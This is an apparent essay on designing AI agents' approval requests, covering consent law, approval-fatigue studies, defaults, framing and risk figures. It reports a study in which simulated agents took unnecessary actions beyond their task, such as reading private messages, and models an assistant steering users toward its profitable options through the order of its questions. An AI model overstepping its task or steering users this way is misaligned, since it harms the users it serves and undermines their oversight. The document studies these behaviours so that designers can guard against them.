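Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is about to place a $200 order for packaging that the shop can't return. There is a 10% chance that the owner would refuse if she read the request, an unwanted order wastes the full $200, and an interruption takes attention worth $1 to her. Acting without asking has an expected cost of 10% × $200 = $20. Asking costs $1, so the assistant should ask, for an expected net gain of $19.

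This assumes that she reads the request. If she reads only one prompt in five and approves the rest by habit, the question prevents only a fifth of the expected loss, or $4, and its net value falls from $19 to $3. If she read fewer than one prompt in 20, asking would cost more than it saved.

Unnecessary questions therefore also reduce the value of necessary ones. Suppose the assistant also asks before every $5 purchase, and the owner would refuse 2% of these. Each question saves at most 10 cents on average and costs $1. If the extra prompts also reduce the share of prompts she reads from a half to a fifth, the net value of the packaging question drops from $9 to $3.

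A developer who fills in the rule from old approval records will probably underestimate the chance of refusal. In the packaging example, a user who reads one prompt in five and refuses 10% of the requests they read will refuse only 2% of all requests. We can't infer from Anthropic's figure of 97% approval for its coding assistant how many requests users would have approved if they had read them all. A developer could get better estimates by running a test in which people have time to read, or by asking users afterwards whether they wanted the action.

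The rule also leaves out mistaken refusals. Average loss is a poor guide when the loss is irreversible. A 0.1% chance of losing family photographs that the owner values at $500 is an average loss of 50 cents, less than the cost of asking, yet most people would want the assistant to ask. Some decisions also belong to the user regardless of the calculation, such as whether to send a resignation letter in her name.

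Developers can handle these cases with fixed tiers. Course slides from UT Austin sort an agent's actions by their consequences and whether they can be reversed. The agent may read files and make reversible local changes automatically, and it notifies the user about reversible changes to shared work. It needs human approval of the exact action before it sends an email or releases software. Deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. The tiers are coarse, but they don't depend on the agent's guess about what the user would say.

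Another option is to make mistakes easier to undo. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews and accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions. If an undo button cut the cost of an unwanted change from $200 to $5, the expected loss in the example would fall to 50 cents, and the assistant could go ahead without asking. Because a leak can't be undone, the file system still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

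*Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's intermediate steps rather than everything at the end. An early mistake that nobody notices can force the agent to start again.

### What people do with approval requests

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides the clearest evidence that approval fails in ordinary use. It draws on 290 public reports from software issue trackers, forums, social media, blogs and a vulnerability database, covering February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290 and then reviewed its work. Problems with user review contributed to 105 cases, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable. The reports can show how approval fails but not how often, because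 people write them when something has gone wrong and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing did.

Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions on permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so fatigue may affect routine prompts more than dangerous ones. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers suspect that care has declined more than people admit.

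Li and colleagues got a lower figure, with only 3 of their 16 participants saying they read prompts carefully. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. With so few participants, the share of careful readers in a similar population could plausibly be from 7% to 43%. The one-in-five reading rate in the packaging example is close to their result, but it is only an illustration.

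The same 16 people then tried two permission systems. The usual one let them allow a tool once or always. The other, which the researchers had built, offered permissions limited to particular folders, recipients or kinds of action. Each participant did three tasks with each system, in varying order. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with the limited version and in 13.3% with the usual one, and 15 of the 16 preferred the limited version. People seem more willing to give a lasting permission when they can see its limits. Participants may also have favored the limited version because the researchers running the study had built it, and most were recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. A study this small can easily miss an uncommon problem. If one user in ten badly misunderstood the options, there would be an 18.5% chance that none of the 16 did.

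*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested what people approve when an agent goes beyond its task. In the study, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in one day. The task required 11 of these actions. The other 7 were unnecessary, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied each action and allowed 40.3% of the unnecessary ones.

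A yes to something outside the original task can be valid consent to a new task, so these approvals shouldn't all be treated as mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Without the phone call, the approval rate is 32%. But people's wishes were less steady than you would assume from an approval log. Before the simulation, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions, and in that group about a quarter of the outcomes didn't match what they had said.

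Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, with no agent waiting for an answer, and could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". Their agents carried out 60% of the unnecessary actions, 20 percentage points more, after adjustment, than in the group that decided everything one at a time (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions, and then they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions that reached them. A person had said yes to 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that ran.

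Participants reported high control over the agent whichever system they used, so an auditor can't rely on users feeling in control. The author preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses in advance, but later added participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment. The actions were also imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own bank records.

A more informative prompt seems to help. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each person decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

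| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the screen showed the user's original instructions word for word, along with the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but not whether sending it was allowed. The reviewer then only had to compare the effect with the instructions.

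Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it around the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the new layout, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, and the analysis was not preregistered. Twenty people per group is too few to settle a difference of this size, even with 960 decisions in total, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Half the requests were forbidden, far more than a user would normally meet, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would respond after dozens of harmless prompts in a row.

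The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description, and reviewers refused more of the legitimate requests. A developer who adopts them should probably ask fewer questions and save the fuller version for actions with serious consequences.

### What the law requires

No single law covers every question an assistant might ask. Whether data protection law applies depends on what the answer authorises and who is asking, so the same question can be covered in one product and not in another.

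The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the most detailed rules on consent. It requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove it, must keep the request distinct from other matters and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory text at the start, call for separate consent to separate kinds of data processing where appropriate. These rules correspond closely to the elements of medical consent, although a court will judge the procedure, since it can't observe what the user was thinking.

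Planet49, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in October 2019, is the leading case on what form consent must take. The company Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies to track the player for advertising. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because a player might not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box, so nobody could objectively establish that the player had agreed. Pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't enough either, since that showed only a wish to play. The court also required the company to say how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could use them. The case concerned EU cookie rules that use the GDPR's definition of consent and apply whether or not the information is personal. The European Commission proposed changes to those rules in November 2025, so developers should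 check the current text.

The GDPR's consent rules apply directly when an assistant asks a question such as "May I read your messages and remember your contacts?" and the company relies on the answer as its legal basis for using personal data. A company can sometimes rely on another basis, such as needing the data to perform a contract, and then the user's yes isn't consent under the GDPR. The user's yes also doesn't count as consent from the people who wrote to her. If the shop owner has customers in the EU, she would normally need a data-processing contract with the new host, but not necessarily new consent from each customer. For questions that involve no personal data, such as which software library to use, the GDPR serves only as a model.

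Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is closer to a general rule against steering. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists three practices on which the Commission may issue guidance, any of which an assistant could easily adopt: giving one choice more prominence, repeatedly asking people who have already answered, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

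But this law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that definition, and small companies are mostly exempt. Article 25 could cover an assistant that a marketplace builds into its own interface, but not where the GDPR or EU law on unfair commercial practices already applies. The law on unfair practices protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling, including by an assistant, but it doesn't protect someone buying for her business, like the shop owner. For most stand-alone assistants, Article 25 is useful only by analogy.

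The EU's AI Act does apply to assistants themselves. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, *significant harm*. A separate ban with the same threshold of harm covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

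The threshold excludes most slanted questions, so an assistant can comply with Article 5 and still fail an audit. The shop's leading question carries a 2% chance of losing $300, which is unlikely to qualify. A question that used deceptive pressure to make a frightened user sign away their savings might qualify. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines include financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. It is less clear how the law would treat a small push that costs a million users a few dollars each.

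California's privacy regulations require *symmetry in choice*: the more privacy-protective path must not be longer, harder or more time-consuming than the less protective one. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails because it offers no way to refuse. An interface can count as a dark pattern, a design that undermines choice, because of its effect alone, even if the company didn't intend that effect. In March 2025, Honda agreed to pay $632,500 to settle a case with the state's privacy agency, which had complained, among other things, that Honda's website required two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to accept them. An amended version of the regulations took effect in January 2026.

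These rules apply to businesses above certain thresholds when they seek consent under California's consumer privacy law or handle privacy requests from Californians. They would cover such a company's assistant if it asked permission to sell the user's data, but not if it asked about packaging. A developer can still use the symmetry rule to test other approval requests.

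## Describing the options

When an assistant has a good reason to ask, it has to turn the decision into a question with possible answers. This involves several small choices, for example whether to offer a menu at all and where to put the recommendation. Each can change what the user picks, though most look like matters of layout.

### An open question or a menu

An open question such as "What would you like me to do about hosting?" leaves the shop owner to think of the options and put her wishes into words. A menu does both for her, but limits her to answers the assistant thought of. LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, which instructs a model on how to use a question tool, allows open questions and menus. The model can ask for free text, one choice from a list, or several choices, and the lists always include "Other".

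People often struggle to write down what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 US adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose similar lotteries for them. The participants later made 13 new choices themselves. An agent that had seen only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent that had only the written instructions and 65% for one that knew nothing about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to predict the new ones as well as the instructions did, provided the two were difficult, because a choice with an obvious answer reveals little about the person who makes it.

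A three-point gap is small, and choosing lotteries is simpler than choosing a job or a supplier. Past choices worked better for 46% of people, and instructions for 28%. The problem with instructions seems to be how people write them, because an agent reached 73% with instructions that Claude had written from the person's choices. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it to act for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

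An assistant can therefore learn more from a concrete choice than from a general question about priorities. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover. Asking "Would you accept a nine-hour layover to save $200?" would have revealed the problem.

A user's past choices reflect any slant in the menus they were made from, while written instructions let the user state a preference that no menu offered. The two can also conflict. When an agent had both and they favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If the decision is important, the assistant should ask the user which to follow.

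### Which options appear

A user can't choose an option that isn't listed, and may not notice that it is missing. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested this with 307 moral dilemmas, some adapted from film plots and some about AI systems in risky situations. One group of people chose between two courses of action. A separate group saw the same two plus a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers used the majority answer. In the group with four options, that answer was one of the two additions in 60% of dilemmas when humans had written the additions and 62% when GPT-5 had.

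If all four options had been equally attractive, participants would have chosen one of the two added options about half the time, so this result isn't strong evidence that people especially like compromises. In dilemmas about safety, they rarely chose either addition. But a two-option question would have recorded every answer as support for one of the original options. The study can't show that any individual changed their mind, because different people answered the two versions. It was also small, with only 31 participants, aged 19 to 34.

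Models can help find the missing option. Judges generally preferred compromises and alternatives written by three language models to those written by people, though the most popular options weren't always the most practical. It is less safe to let models decide whether a menu is complete. Fifteen models chose the added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had, while people chose both kinds at about the same rate. The two sets covered different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to have a person check any menu that one model writes and another approves.

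The writer should check for three options that are easy to forget: leaving things as they are, a smaller or reversible version of the action, and anything the user has already suggested. The writer should also remove options that no sensible user would take, because they make the others look better.

### "Neither", "later" and "tell me more"

If a menu has only two options, users who dislike both, users who are busy and users who don't yet understand the question may all choose the same one, and the assistant then records a preference that none of them holds.

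"Neither" should have its own button. "Later" should let the user set a date; otherwise, the assistant can keep asking until the user says yes. "Tell me more" should give the same kinds of facts about every option and then return to the same question. If it explains only the action the assistant proposed, it promotes that action to users who hesitated.

### Order

People often read down a list only until they reach something acceptable. In 1987, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin reported an experiment in a US survey that asked people which qualities they most wanted in a child. People chose a quality more often when it appeared near the top of the printed list. When people hear a list instead, they often favor the last items, because those are easiest to remember. A voice assistant may therefore bias users toward the last options rather than the first.

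Shuffling the options, as Choi and colleagues did, evens out the effect of option order across users. Dates and prices are easier to read in sequence, so the assistant can instead list them in ascending order for half the users and descending order for the other half. Neither method helps the individual user who stops at the first acceptable answer, and only a list short enough to read to the end protects her.

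### Defaults

A default is what happens if the user changes nothing. It may be a ticked box, a highlighted button or whatever an agent does when nobody replies. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, give three reasons people keep a default. They may take it as advice, see it as the way things already are, or find it easier to leave alone. The researchers found stronger effects when a default worked in either of the first two ways.

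A meta-analysis combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, each comparing an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. In the 38 datasets where people chose between two options, pre-selecting one raised its share by an average of 27 percentage points. Results varied widely across all 58 datasets. Pre-selecting an option clearly made it more popular in 46, had no clear effect in ten, and made it less popular in two.

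Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so an average of published results can be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and, if anything, found the reverse. They estimated that eight studies were missing, and adding these raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80 standard deviations. They warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

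The evidence on nudges in general is more disputed. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich*, defend their review of more than 200 studies, which put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations before correction for publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with that correction and got 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, their estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and they considered the evidence undecided. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, came to a similarly negative conclusion about climate nudges.

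Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero hides a wide spread. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive, and the correction assumes a symmetrical spread, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. There may instead be few negative effects, many tiny positive ones and some large ones, and the data can't show which is true. The blog also calculates that, in the corrected models, the positive effects still average 0.26 to 0.44. But the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, so this figure shows how much effects vary, not that a nudge chosen in advance will work.

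This dispute gives developers no reliable figure for the effect of defaults, but they can't assume that a ticked box is harmless. Approval prompts may be a particularly bad place for one, because users often answer an agent's prompts in seconds. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), by White and colleagues, reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had little time, and little or none when they had longer.

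The simplest remedy is to leave every option unselected, as EU consent law requires in some cases. The agent still needs a rule for what to do if the user doesn't reply. OpenClaw, an AI agent, waits 15 minutes by default and then continues with its best judgment. Anthropic's question tool keeps the task paused until the user answers. Waiting can do harm if the user is asleep while a website is down, but the user can plan for either rule if the question states what will happen without a reply. Unless delay is dangerous, an agent that gets no reply should take the course that is easiest to reverse.

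### Labels and adjectives

People may answer a question differently when the same outcome is described in different words. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. He asked half of a sample of Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, while 54% of the second group would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported further experiments with the two verbs in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, and other researchers found similar differences in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

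One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh, while "allow" can suggest approval. Another is that people without strong views are reluctant to either forbid or allow something. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asks whether the verb changes the attitude people call to mind or only how they match it to the available answers. If it changed only the matching, a wider range of answers might help, but Frankovic reports similar differences on some questions that use a scale instead of yes and no.

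Changing the wording of a question doesn't always change the answers. In a 1989 US survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, says that double-digit differences are the exception. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, attribute one wording effect to cultural values, so a label tested in one country may affect answers differently in another.

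An agent's prompt could ask "Allow the agent to read your messages?" or "Block the agent from reading your messages?" If users behaved like Rugg's respondents, more of them would give the agent access when asked the second question. People may be more careful about their own messages than about a question of public policy, but the prompt doesn't have to depend on that. It can ask "What should the agent do about your messages?" and offer the answers "Read them" and "Leave them unread".

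Labels also slant a question when they name an option by its benefit. CBS News and *The New York Times* asked Americans whether the Iraq war had been worth its costs. Early in the war, more people said yes when the question mentioned removing Saddam Hussein than when it mentioned the result of the war, though the difference later shrank or disappeared. "The cheaper host" likewise mentions a benefit, so the label should be "the new host", with the saving listed among the facts.

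The user may not see the label as the developer wrote it. In *Structured Input Showdown*, an informal comparison of coding tools, the developer jianliao found that Claude Code shortened long descriptions to fit the screen, while Codex often reduced them to keywords. The test is easy to repeat. The first few words of the label should include whatever would change the decision, and a reviewer should check the screen as the user sees it.

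### Presuppositions

"When should I move your shop?" assumes that the shop will move. To object, the owner has to notice the assumption and reject the question instead of answering it. Agree-or-disagree questions can have a similar problem. The polling company YouGov gives the example of asking people whether they agree that the British government isn't doing enough to help Ukraine. It calls the question unbalanced because the text mentions agreeing but not disagreeing.

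A writer can find the assumptions in a question by answering no and checking which claims that answer still accepts. A user who says "No, don't move my shop to the faster host tonight" rejects the move but still accepts that the new host is faster. If the user would accept a claim by answering either yes or no, the claim is an assumption. The assistant should verify it and state it separately as a fact, or remove it.

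### Where the recommendation goes

OpenClaw instructs the model to put the option it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to its label. This is convenient for a user who wants to get on with the task, and the label makes the advice visible. The returned answer includes the word, so a log will show that the user took the recommended option. But that option benefits from its position as well as the assistant's endorsement, and the label gives no reason for the recommendation.

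The position of the recommendation hardly matters for a routine choice, such as the name of a temporary folder. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the recommendation should come after all the options, with its reason, and shouldn't determine their order. An auditor can then vary the order and the advice separately, and even a hurried user will come to the alternatives before the advice.

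### Steering through the choice of questions

An assistant can follow all this advice and still largely decide the outcome by choosing which question to ask next. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) show how with a mathematical model in *Controlling the Conversation*. The assistant knows what it gains from each item but not what the user would think of it, and the user doesn't know the items yet. Each question divides the items into groups. The user senses each group's average value and picks the best group. The next question divides that group, and so on until one item is left.

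Suppose the shop owner needs a hosting plan, and plans A, B and C would be worth 6, 0 and 10 to her. The assistant can open in two ways:

- "Would you like plan A or something else?" She compares 6 with the average of B and C, which is 5, and takes A.
- "Would you like plan C or something else?" She compares 10 with the average of A and B, which is 3, and takes C.

Both questions are accurate, equally short and free of adjectives. A reviewer checking them sentence by sentence would pass both, yet the first leaves the user with a plan worth 6 when she could have had one worth 10. She probably wouldn't complain. Banchio and colleagues prove that a user in their model, given the averages she saw, never wishes she had picked a different group earlier. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an assistant isn't steering their choices.

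The assistant's power is limited because the item the user ends up with must be worth at least the average of the whole set. That average is 5.33 here, so no series of questions could get her to choose plan B. The assistant can also fail by being predictable. Suppose it earns most from B, less from A and nothing from C. If it always opens with B, she rejects it, compares A directly with C and takes C. It would have done better to open with A, when "something else" still included plan B, which is worthless to her and lowered the average. Since the assistant doesn't know her tastes, it can't tell which opening will work.

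The assistant's best policy is to choose its opening question at random. With *n* plans, this guarantees the assistant, on average, at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it could have gained if it had known the user's tastes. That share is half with three plans and a tenth with eleven. No fixed order of questions can guarantee any particular share.

A random order doesn't prove neutrality, because a steering assistant would randomise too. A fair shuffle puts every plan first equally often, while the steering policy favours the profitable plans and never opens with the least profitable one. Banchio, writing for Bocconi University, suggests that this randomness complicates calls for full transparency, because a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. But in the model, the platform bears the loss from that fragility. A company could publish how often each option comes first without revealing what the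 next user will see.

Shuffling the options fairly can't restore a missing option, correct a slanted label or fix a vague "something else". In the model, if the assistant opened with each plan equally often, the owner would still end up with A a third of the time. If it showed all three plans separately, she would take C whatever the assistant earns. Showing every option doesn't work for a long list, such as 200 restaurants. The assistant should then ask about the user's own criteria first, say what each answer rules out and let the user go back.

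Being able to leave also protects the user. If she might go elsewhere, the assistant's best strategy is to give every option some chance of appearing, because she might have stayed for one it hid. If she can't go elsewhere and doesn't know that other options exist, its best strategy is to show only the most profitable one.

This is theory, and the paper makes no claims about how practical such policies are. Real users don't calculate averages, often know something about the options, and can ask what "something else" includes. But the example only assumes that a user might accept a decent suggestion because the alternatives are vague, which most people have done.

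### Rewriting the shop's options

The shop's question was "Shall I move your shop to the faster, cheaper host tonight?" The owner probably hasn't been thinking about hosting, so a menu will help her more than an open question. The first draft has two options:

> "Move to the faster, cheaper host tonight" or "Keep the present host"

The adjectives go first. The opening should no longer assume a move, so it becomes "Which host should your shop use?" The word "tonight" stays in one label, since that is when the assistant would act, but an owner who dislikes the timing now needs another answer. A single "Decide later" provides one without adding more versions of moving. With a request for more information and a space for her own answer, the menu becomes:

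> **Which host should your shop use?**
>
> - Keep the current host
> - Move to the new host tonight
> - Decide later, on a date I choose
> - Tell me more about both hosts
> - Something else (type your answer)
>
> If you don't reply, your shop will stay on the current host.

No option is selected by default. The software randomizes the order of the first two options and keeps the other three in place so that users can find them. Any recommendation appears below the menu with its reason. To judge that reason, the user needs figures for the cost, the saving and the risk.

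## Stating the trade-offs in numbers

The menu now has fair labels, but nothing in it helps the owner choose between the hosts. If an assistant added that the new host is "cheaper" and that moving carries "a small risk", the owner would still have to guess the size of the saving and of the risk.

### How people read words for risk

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands words like "rare" and "common" in health information. On average, people took "rare" to mean a 10% chance and "common" to mean 59%. But in the few studies that reported the full range, individual answers ran from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common", so one person can take "rare" to mean a higher chance than another takes "common" to mean.

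Official definitions don't solve the problem. European guidelines for medicine leaflets define "rare" as a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, but the average reader takes it to mean 10%, a hundred times the top of that range. A glossary may not help much either. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research on the scale of terms that climate scientists use. Readers who had a table translating the words into numbers misread them only slightly less than readers without one. An assistant should therefore put the number in the question itself. Most people seem to want this too. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words.

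"Safer" is vague in another way, because it compares two risks without giving the level of either. If one host causes outages in 20 of every 1,000 moves, a host that causes them in 10 is safer, but so is a host that causes them in 19. "Small" is partly an opinion, since a loss that a large retailer would ignore could ruin a one-person shop. If the assistant thinks a risk is small, it can say so in its recommendation, where the user expects an opinion.

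### What medicine has learned from decision aids

Doctors have to describe trade-offs like these to patients, and many use a patient decision aid, which is a pamphlet, video or web page that states the decision, describes the options (including no change) and helps patients work out what matters most to them. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) collaboration publishes quality criteria for these aids. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists the criteria for presenting probabilities. An aid should specify the population and the period, and use the same denominator, period and scale for every outcome it compares. It should also describe the uncertainty and show both positive and negative frames, such as survival and death rates.

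*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review published by the medical research organisation Cochrane, covered 209 randomised trials with a total of 107,698 participants. People who used a decision aid scored 11.9 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than people who received usual care. They were 1.94 times as likely to perceive the risks accurately and 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. The aids made no difference to regret. The reviewers have high certainty in the results on knowledge and risk perception, but only moderate certainty in the result on choices, which comes from 21 of the trials.

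The two ratios are hard to interpret without a starting level, since 1.94 could describe a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 78%. The trials also tested whole aids, so they can't separate the effect of the figures from that of the exercises on values. A patient considering surgery will also spend longer on the decision than a user who wants an agent to continue its task. The results support giving people structured facts about each option, but they don't show how much a short prompt can achieve.

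Even specialists struggle to present options evenly. According to *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids*, 19 of 21 aids for early breast cancer were unbalanced. Sixteen included statistics, but only 5 of those displayed them in a similar way for each option.

### Making the figures comparable

Suppose a quick method of moving the shop causes an outage in 2 moves out of 100, and a slower method causes one in 1 out of 100. All of these descriptions are accurate:

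| Description | Kind of figure |
|---|---|
| "The quick method doubles the risk of an outage." | Relative |
| "The quick method reduces the number of smooth moves by about 1%." | Relative, counting smooth moves |
| "The quick method raises the risk by one percentage point." | Absolute difference |
| "Of every 100 moves, 2 cause an outage with the quick method and 1 with the slow method." | Absolute, with both levels |

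An assistant that favoured the slow method could say "doubles", and one that favoured the quick method could say "about 1%". Only the last description lets the owner work out the other three. "Doubles", for example, would also be true of a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million.

The absolute figures should therefore come first, and the relative one is rarely needed. *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021), an expert review for IPDAS, reports that relative figures alone make effects look larger and reduce understanding, among clinicians as well as patients. In its example, a treatment cuts deaths from 5 in 100 to 4 in 100, which an advertiser could call a 20% reduction. It also cites a review of US guidelines on cancer screening and prevention, many of which gave the benefits in relative terms and the harms in absolute terms.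 This makes the benefits look larger beside the harms, even if every figure is correct.

The options also need a common denominator. "2 in 100" and "1 in 100" are easy to compare, whereas "1 in 50" and "1 in 100" put the larger number next to the smaller risk. The companion review, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021), advises against the "1 in x" form altogether because it slightly but consistently raises perceived risk. If one risk is 2% and another is 0.1%, the assistant can write "20 in 1,000" and "1 in 1,000".

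Readers also need to know what a percentage is a percentage of. Bonner and colleagues describe a patient whose doctor says that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of sexual problems. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients have them, but the patient may think she will have them in a third or more of her own sexual encounters. Similarly, an owner who reads "2% chance of an outage" might expect the shop to be offline 2% of the time, or about 14 hours a month. Writing "Of every 100 such moves, 2 cause an outage" prevents this misreading.

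Figures for different options should cover the same period, because people tend to overlook the period and compare only the numbers. Suppose one host has a 1% chance of failing each month and another has a 6% chance of failing each year. Over a year, the first host has about an 11% chance of failing at least once, if the months are independent, so it is the riskier choice even though its stated figure is lower.

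### Survival and mortality

A description can follow all of this advice and still give only the good outcome or only the bad one. Barbara McNeil and colleagues tested the effect of that choice in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Carleton College's *Options for treating a cancer*, a classroom version of the problem, gives these outcomes for every 100 patients:

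| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Some people saw the chances of living and others saw the chances of dying. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive when people saw the chances of living. According to *Puzzle*, a short retelling on the website Statistics.com, 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read about survival and 50% when they read about mortality, a framing effect of 34 percentage points among people who should know the subject well. A likely reason is that 10 deaths against none stands out more than 90 survivors against 100.

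In the 1981 disease problem, the favourable wording made people avoid the gamble, but here it made them more willing to accept the treatment that might kill them immediately. *Numbers do not add up* finds the same reversal in later research on medical treatments. A writer therefore can't correct a one-sided figure by guessing which way it pushes people. Giving both halves of the figure is better, but one still has to come first, so some of the effect may remain.

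### The harm, the cost of refusing and what can't be undone

A probability means little without the size of the harm. "An outage" could last five minutes or a weekend, and a 2-in-100 chance of losing $300 is very different from a 2-in-100 chance of losing the customer list. People may underrate a probability when nobody explains what the outcome would mean for them. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on bone health, reports that patients often see a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate. The shop question should put the $300 in the same sentence as the 2 in 100.

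If the question omits the consequences of refusing, refusing seems to have none. Over a year, keeping the current host costs the owner $480 more than moving, so the question should include that figure. If the current host were about to close, the question should include that too. The wording should stay plain, because "you will lose $480" would push her towards moving.

Two actions with the same failure rate can have very different consequences if only one is reversible. Suppose 5 of every 100 disk clean-ups remove a file the user later wants. The user can restore all 5 files within 30 days if the software keeps deleted files that long, but none if it erases them immediately. "5 in 100 remove a file you need" describes both cases, so the assistant has to add whether the user can get the file back, and for how long.

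### Where the assistant's figures come from

An assistant can get a number by counting past cases, calculating from known quantities or guessing, and the user can't tell which from the number alone. In the shop question, the 2 in 100 should come from records of similar moves. The $300 is an estimate based on the shop's usual sales, and the assistant should state this in the question because the owner may know that tomorrow is her busiest day.

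Guesses are the least reliable source of numbers. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model's stated confidence is only more text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. Researchers can test this by measuring *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and results. A well-calibrated model's answers are right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

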